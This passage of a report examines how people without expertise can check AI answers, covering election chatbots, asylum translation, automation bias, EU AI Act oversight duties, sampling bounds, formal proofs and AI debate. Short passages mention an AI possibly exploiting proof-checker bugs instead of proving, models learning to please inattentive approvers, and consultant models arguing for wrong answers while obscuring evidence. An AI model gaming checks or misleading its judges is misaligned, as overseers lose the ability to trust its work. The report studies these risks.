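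Even when the place is clear, answers can be worse in a language other than English. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states. They used the models behind free chatbots in June 2026, with web search turned on. In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, but the size of the drop varied. GPT-5.5 fell by 7 percentage points and Muse Spark by 23, from 61% to 38%.

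About two-thirds of the overall drop came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

A shortage of official pages in Spanish is a more plausible explanation than general scarcity, since Spanish has plenty of text and speakers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a separate election study in which only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. The gap had already appeared in a 2024 test reported by Fortune (2024), in which more than half of the Spanish answers about elections contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones.

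### Voting rules that vary by state

A nonprofit founded by Gardner commissioned the study, which tested seven chatbots on the 2026 midterm elections. American states set many of their own voting rules, so the questions tested how well current chatbots know local law. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

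Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

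De la Fuente and colleagues compared states, and size does not explain the differences between them. Ohio, one of the larger states, had the highest share of inaccurate or outdated responses, at 28%, while Georgia had the lowest, at 7%. The three states with the lowest accuracy (Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina) all have complicated rules that changed recently.

In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature cannot be verified have five calendar days after the election to correct the problem. Five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days, which could lead a voter to act too late. No model did well in Arizona, which suggests that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio the best model scored 83% and the worst 30%, so using a better model would have prevented many of the errors. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately picked states with recent changes or disputes and asked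 each question only once, so these rankings are rough.

A Washington Post test, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), shows more directly how scarce local information can cause an error. Schaul and Duncan requested guides for an address in every US county. Of the guides that named a congressional district, 22% named the wrong one. For Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT had copied its mistake from a small website whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and labeled much of the content as AI-generated. When few people publish about a place, one bad page can determine the answer. Schaul and Duncan do not report whether this happened more often in small counties.

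### Translation where interpreters are scarce

Asylum cases come closest to testing the second half of the hypothesis. Applicants in the United States must fill out their forms in English, and the ACLU of Florida reports that some people stay in detention longer because immigration courts cannot find adequate interpreters for their languages. Machine translation is an obvious way to make up for the shortage.

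*Incident 532* in the AI Incident Database describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US agency denied because her written and spoken accounts differed. A translation tool had allegedly changed "I" to "we" in the written account. Neither an official who reads only English nor an applicant who reads only Pashto could notice such an error.

Nobody seems to have measured how common such errors are. News reports often repeat a figure of 40%. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) traces it to one translator, who estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had run into problems with machine translation. He worked with Respond Crisis Translation, which provides human translators. The group's own page, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, quotes a translator making a different claim, that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be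 incorrect if they relied on machine translation. Neither claim is an error rate, and both predate current language models.

Serious errors also happen in languages with many interpreters. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. According to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), the Spanish version was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. After professional interpreters examined the exchange, a federal court ruled that the driver had not clearly consented and threw out the evidence. A Pennsylvania court did the same after a similar search in 2018, when the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them.

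Experts in Spanish could show the court what had gone wrong, but a Pashto speaker with the same problem may not find an expert. The known cases therefore probably understate the errors in rarer languages.

Having experts does not ensure that they review an AI's work. The UK's Home Office uses AI to summarize asylum cases, but its subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

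Lee (2026) describes *AA v SOSHD*, a British asylum appeal decided in October 2026. A witness had written a letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT. The appellant's solicitors filed the translation without removing the chatbot's closing offer to adjust the wording, and the judge was the first to notice. Nobody showed that the translation was wrong or argued that it weakened the evidence. Only the witness's daughter had compared it with the Arabic.

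## Does a human reviewer without the expertise help?

An organization that can't get an expert can ask a non-expert to review the AI's answers. For example, a housing charity might have a volunteer read each AI-drafted court paper before the tenant files it. Chatbot companies similarly tell users to check important information themselves. This review is cheap, but it only helps if the reviewer catches errors that would otherwise do harm.

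A volunteer with no legal training can help with the California tenant's draft by asking her whether the facts in it are right. He may notice that it dates her last rent payment to March on one page and April on the next. If something looks odd, he can refuse to send it. But he can't tell whether the defense it raises is a good one under California law, or whether a better one is missing.

He would also struggle to check the draft against its sources. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of an AI answer about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The answer sounds reasonable, but not to a lawyer who has read the case behind it.

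### Lay people using chatbots for medical problems

The best experiment on this comes from medicine. In 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants either consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

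Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and picked the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these people at picking the course of action and better at naming conditions.

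Some of the loss happened when people described the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. More was lost when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were right, compared with 38.7% of those people listed at the end, so people's choices were only slightly better than picking suggestions at random.

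A few participants did better, using methods that don't require a medical degree. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

The models are now old, and the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better. At least one of the problems probably carries over to law, because our tenant also has to choose which facts to tell the chatbot. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without lawyers are the most likely to cause a model error and the least able to detect it.

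### How lay people judge legal advice

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey in which 16.3% of people with a legal dispute in the last two years had asked a chatbot for help with it. How well can they judge the chatbot's answers?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked UK residents how confident they would feel acting on answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each person saw nine answers by lawyers and nine by GPT-4o. When the source was hidden, 50 people rated their confidence at an average of 7.23 out of 9 for the AI's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller gap in the same direction. Another group, who knew the source of each answer, did not prefer the AI's advice. In a third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of text apart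 better than chance, so mistaking the AI's answers for a lawyer's does not explain the preference.

The ratings measured confidence rather than correctness, but one question shows how the two can differ. A homeowner said that the council had rejected a planned metal fence. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. Both answers are fluent and cite legislation, and only a reader who knows planning law can see that GPT-4o's leaves out the most useful point.

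Similarly, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 non-experts gave about the same ratings to answers written by doctors and to AI answers that doctors had marked as inaccurate.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which AI systems to trust. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

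The questions were deliberately hard for laypeople, and few real chatbots are wrong every time. But the missing feedback is realistic, because people often can't judge the quality of legal advice even after using it.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other websites. People describing actual legal problems mention checking less often. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI on their own legal matters. Only 17.3% described checking the advice independently, and in 19.6% of the threads, the poster asked other Reddit users to assess it. Some of the rest may have checked without saying so. Fifteen of the posters had compared several chatbots, which is weak protection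 if models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the Colombian test.

Coming across fabricated citations seems to make people more careful. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had seen fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never seen one rated theirs at 2.8. The survey can't show that the experience caused the extra checking. If it did, people are learning to look for invented cases rather than omissions.

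### When a reviewer makes the answers worse

A reviewer can correct wrong answers but can also spoil right ones. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and that the reviewer keeps a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones. Then:

accuracy after review = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Review improves on the AI alone only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − *a*) × *r* is greater than *a* × (1 − *k*), where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *k* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps.

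*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports results on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw its answer and a written explanation kept 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was therefore 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%, which is higher than the AI's. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, which is lower than they would have scored by always copying it.

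If the same reviewers check an AI that is right 95% of the time, and *k* and *r* stay the same, accuracy after review is 87%, which is worse than no review. Review stops helping once the AI is right about 81% of the time. Real reviewers would probably overrule a better AI less often, so the exact threshold doesn't mean much. But a better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so reviewers need more skill to improve on its accuracy.

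The LSAT is also a favorable case for laypeople, because it tests reasoning and not legal knowledge. A careful reader can follow the explanation and find the flaw in it, but can't tell just from reading legal work that a statute it cites has changed.

### Experts miss errors too

Expertise helps, but it does not remove *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

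| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions from the AI hurt every group's performance, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist them. The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who watched reviewers only while the AI was working well would not know which of them could catch its mistakes.

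Training in the use of AI is not a reliable remedy. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that it scored 14 percentage points below the group with error-free suggestions, which scored 84.9%.

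The same pattern appears in software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote short programs, some of which contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants readily noticed defects that made the tests fail.

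A visible failure also made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Professional developers rely on visible signals too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

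Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record a web-browsing agent gives its user so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

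### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that human reviewers are capable. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles deal with the people who oversee those systems.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, overseers must be able to:

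- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

A layperson can do the last two, at least in the sense of pressing a button. But if the output is a legal argument, interpreting it correctly takes a lawyer or someone with nearly the same expertise. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that rules of this kind list what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can.

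Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes close to requiring a qualified reviewer, but the Act does not define the necessary competence or require case-by-case review of most outputs. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it finds that the system may present a serious enough risk.

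Whether these duties apply depends largely on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its main entry on justice covers AI used by courts or on their behalf to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Other entries cover some police uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence, and AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications.

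Legal advice to consumers is not on the list, so a chatbot that writes a tenant's defense is not high-risk merely because it gives legal advice, though a tool that helps a judge analyze that defense can be. The tenant wouldn't count as a deployer, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. For an ordinary legal chatbot, the more relevant duty is to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. All this assumes that the Act applies, which it can even when the provider is outside the EU.

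The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 26 makes no exception for deployers who cannot find a competent overseer. Suppose an asylum office wants AI to assess the reliability of statements written in Pashto, which none of its staff can read. The office could hire a competent person from elsewhere, since the Act does not require overseers to be employees or work on site. It could also train its staff, or narrow the AI's task to something they can judge. If none of that is possible, the plain reading is that the office may not use the system for this purpose. Appointing a clerk who cannot read the statements would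 not satisfy the duty. No court has tested this interpretation, and a deployer could argue that "necessary" competence means knowing how to operate the system.

A deployer may also lack information about the system itself. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. The builder may not get enough technical detail from the model's maker to show that it complies, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer who uses the software. A court that buys a tool built the same way could have the same problem.

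### Is nominal review worse than none?

A review that catches few errors may still do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies then give agencies false confidence to adopt flawed systems and a way to avoid accountability for them.

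The first harm is misplaced blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little real control over it. Like the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. If the charity's volunteer approves a draft that omits a defense, an inquiry may find that he approved it and stop there. New York's model rule carries a similar risk for tenants who represent themselves.

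The second harm is that nominal review can displace better safeguards. A charity that counts the volunteer's signature as its quality control has less reason to test the chatbot before using it, limit it to simple cases, or pay a lawyer to check a sample of the drafts. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage can grow. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and their skills fade. If companies then train new models on these approvals, they may teach the models to produce whatever inattentive people accept.

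The experiments strongly support the premise that unqualified reviewers miss most substantive errors. They provide much less support for the claim that nominal review is worse than no review, because they didn't measure whether organizations with a nominal reviewer drop other safeguards or whether investigators blame the reviewer. Both are plausible, but the case for them is mostly argument and example.

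The main argument for a reviewer without the expertise is that a person who can stop the process limits harm even without knowing the right answer. The programmers noticed visible failures, and some mistakes in legal filings are just as visible. In the British asylum appeal, anyone who read the translated letter to the end could have seen the chatbot's offer to adjust the wording. Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover debts, relies partly on this kind of control when it asks clients to approve each step.

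Stopping a draft is also easier than correcting it. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and the volunteer stops two of those and six of the 90 good ones. He misses 80% of the bad drafts, and most of the drafts he stops are fine. His review is still worthwhile if a bad filing does more than three times as much harm as a needless delay, which it easily could when someone could lose their home.

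This reply works only if stopping a draft is safe and the reviewer does more than sign off. A volunteer who never stops a draft provides no protection, and a charity could check for this by adding a few drafts with known errors to his pile. He also needs somewhere to send the drafts he stops. If he holds the tenant's draft while he looks for a lawyer, she may miss her deadline.

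## How can answers be checked without an expert reading each one?

The charity's volunteer can stop a draft that looks odd, but he still needs a way to find out whether it is right. If no expert can read every draft, some of the checking has to rely on a computer, court records, an expert who reads only a sample, or another AI. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the checks available for AI that does scientific research. Formal verifiers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments. Human judgment is near the bottom, and a model's opinion comes last. The ranking makes sense for law too, except that formal verifiers can check very little of what lawyers do.

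### Proofs that a computer checks

*Formal verification* is a computer check that a proof or program satisfies an exactly stated specification. In mathematics, the specification is the theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians write the proof in a language that a computer can check. The most popular such language is Lean.

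People used to write formal proofs themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and fills about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the grounds, which amount to a yes to each of these questions:

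1. Does the formal statement express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is every step of the proof valid?

Computers did nearly all the work in the last three checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the official statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked the proof's steps. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker finished in 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on powerful machines.

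The community used several proof checkers because any one may have a bug, and independent checkers are unlikely to share one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless asked. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

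That left the first question for people to answer. Fortunately, the statement is two lines long. In ordinary notation, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and *s* is a complex number, it is:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll published their work on it, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. A reader who trusts the two lines of that statement and the checkers doesn't need to read the other 17 million lines.

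### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A computer will also accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody meant to prove. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and compiles.

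This mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would compile too, and Fermat could prove that case. The computer would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

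Readers can assume too much about what a computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, which a computer can check. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, so the computer check does not cover the main result.

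Checking the statement of a formally proved theorem can itself take an expert a long time. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not, as of mid-November, met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof exists, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is decent evidence, but weaker than the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

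For software, the specification describes what a program must do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with its partner Theorem. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The AI also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

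The specifications came from existing tests that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes. Claude extended the no-crash claim from the inputs tried to every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a computer. They exclude faulty hardware and programs that run several tasks at once.

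More importantly for our tenant, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A court-deadline calculator could pass this kind of proof and return the wrong date every time. To rule that out, someone has to specify the right date. Anthropic's team did prove this kind of correctness for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, which has a published technical standard to check it against.

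When no such document exists, people can test a specification against the software it describes. The team also built an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the mismatches were known edge cases.

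### Why most legal questions lack an exact specification

The tenant's filing deadline is one part of her problem that can be specified exactly. A programmer could define court days from the court's calendar and prove that a program returns the right date for every possible date of service. A California lawyer would need to read the rule once, and thousands of tenants could then use the program without a lawyer reading each result. The legal service LawFairy, for example, relies on encoded rules.

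Even here, the proof shows only that the deadline follows from the rule and the facts entered. It can't confirm that the tenant entered the right date of service, or that the rule is still in force. After California replaced its five-day limit, a program proved correct for the old rule would have kept giving the old deadline.

Most of her other questions are harder to specify. Suppose her heating has been broken for a month and she wants to know whether that is a defense. The answer may depend on whether the defect was serious enough and whether the landlord had a reasonable time to fix it. Courts decide what "serious" and "reasonable" mean case by case. A programmer could define a serious defect as ten days below a certain temperature, and a computer could apply that definition perfectly, but no court would have to follow it.

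Proving that a draft leaves out no good defense would also require a complete list of defenses and the exact conditions for each. Such a list may be feasible for evictions in one state, where the tick boxes on a court's standard form are a rough start. It is much less feasible for a chatbot that takes questions on any area of law. There is no specification for which argument to lead with, because that depends on how a particular judge will react.

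Formal verification still needs a lawyer, but the lawyer checks each rule once instead of checking every answer. This saves the most work when many people have the same narrow question and the law rarely changes.

### Checking citations against court records

Citation checkers do something similar on a small scale. Their specification is that every citation in the draft must match a real case, and a computer can test that without understanding any law.

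An American case citation usually consists of a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of books that contains the decision, and a page number. The checker finds citations in this form in the filing and looks each one up in a database. The checker that Hicks describes uses a database of more than 18 million citations and flags any citation in the filing that it can't find there. A good checker also compares the name of the case, because a chatbot may attach an invented name to a real volume and page. It can also compare quotations word for word with the published opinion.

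Users can wrongly trust a citation or wrongly reject one. If the tenant pastes her whole draft into the free web version, it checks only the first citation it finds, and she may think they all passed. The version that checks a whole brief is meant for developers. A citation that the checker can't find may belong to a real case that the database lacks, so she shouldn't delete it without looking elsewhere.

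A lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point, so someone still has to read the opinion. Word-for-word comparison can catch a false statement only if it is in quotation marks, so it would have missed the inaccurate descriptions in the corrected *Leiske v. Kidd* brief.

An argument can be bad even if all its citations are correct. If the draft wrongly concedes that the tenant owes the full rent, every case in it can still be real and accurately described. A citation checker can't detect the missing defense because the draft contains no text about it to look up.

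Checking citations alone would fix little. In Legal Research Bench, far more answers missed an important point than failed only because of a bad citation. Those answers came from AI agents that could search for cases. A chatbot without search probably invents more cases, so a citation check would help its users more.

Hicks also describes a connector that lets an AI assistant search court records while it writes. This should make the assistant invent less, but it could still misread a case. The same organization is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. It would help the tenant spot overturned cases without a paid subscription.

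### Experts who read a sample

An expert who can't read every draft may still be able to read some. A charity could send a random sample of drafts to a California lawyer in another city, who reads them when time allows. The charity could use the results to estimate how often the service is wrong and decide whether to keep offering it. The review wouldn't help a tenant whose draft isn't in the sample, or one who files before the lawyer has read her draft.

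Suppose the lawyer reads *n* drafts and finds no errors. How high could the true error rate still be? If a share *p* of all drafts contain an error, the chance that *n* random drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We look for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives:

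*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of *n* answers contains no errors, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%.

| Drafts read, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
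| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The real error rate may be far below the bound, but a bound of 1% still allows up to 1,000 wrong answers in a service that gives 100,000. One mistake among the 300 drafts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Current legal AI would rarely produce a sample with no flawed drafts on broad questions, since even the best system passes only about half of Legal Research Bench. If the lawyer found 30 flawed drafts out of 300, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a range of roughly 7% to 14%. The rule of three is more useful for narrow tasks, such as calculating a deadline, where a system might make almost no mistakes.

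The bound depends on how many drafts the lawyer reads and hardly at all on how many the service produces. If each draft takes an hour to review, 300 drafts take 300 hours. For a service that produces 10,000 drafts a year, that is less than two minutes of a lawyer's time per draft. A small charity with 300 clients a year would have to pay for a review of every draft to get the same assurance. Sampling therefore costs large services much less per draft, and small services that use the same system for the same kind of case may need to pool their results.

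The calculation assumes that the lawyer notices every error. If the lawyer notices only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). With *d* at one half, finding no errors in 300 drafts shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Automation bias makes missed errors a real concern. To reduce that bias, the lawyer could read the tenant's facts and list the defenses before opening the AI's draft. This takes longer, but it is the best way to find omissions.

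The sample must also be random. A charity may want the lawyer to see the riskiest drafts as well, such as those where the model gave different answers when asked the same question again, which was a warning sign in *Place Matters*. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the hand-picked drafts can't count toward the 300.

### What happens when something changes

The rule of three describes the drafts from which the sample came. It applies to next month's drafts only if nothing important has changed.

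The law may change. Suppose the lawyer had found 300 correct deadlines under California's old five-day limit. If the model kept applying that limit after the new one took effect, every later deadline would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the clean record. The charity needs somebody to track changes in the law and restart the count for the affected questions. The rest of the record may still be valid.

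The users may change as well. Suppose 290 of the 300 sampled drafts were for tenants who wrote in English and 10 for tenants who wrote in Spanish. Ten error-free drafts are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. If half of the users later wrote in Spanish, the overall error rate could be 13%, even if every English draft was correct. Such a gap is plausible, since all six chatbots that de la Fuente and colleagues tested on voting rules did worse in Spanish. A charity that expects such a shift should sample each group separately, which means checking more drafts.

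Changes to the model are probably the most frequent problem. A new version can be worse than the old one, as GPT-6 Sol was on Legal Research Bench. Past results are some evidence about a similar model, but the charity can't use the formula to work out how much. The cautious approach is to restart the count at zero with each new version. If the lawyer reads 25 drafts a month and finds no errors, the bound is about 11% after one month and about 4% after three. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the charity will never get below about 4% at this pace.

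The charity could ask the provider to keep an old version available, or it could read more drafts just after each update. Either way, it has to know which version wrote which draft. AI developers don't always keep or publish this kind of record. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Clinical trials of autonomous medical systems have a related problem, because they test one version on one group of patients.

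### AI that reviews AI

Another AI could read every draft within seconds, at little cost, in almost any language. The question is whether its judgment adds much.

When a tenant asks one chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the answer, researchers call the setup *consultancy*. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope the judge will need less knowledge to spot a bad argument after an opponent has pointed out the flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

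Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without expertise in the subject. They wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants picked a claim, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

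Debate raised the volunteers' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, where a single model argued for one claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are real, but guessing at random between two claims would be right 50% of the time, so a volunteer who was right 58% of the time would still be a poor judge of whether to file a draft.

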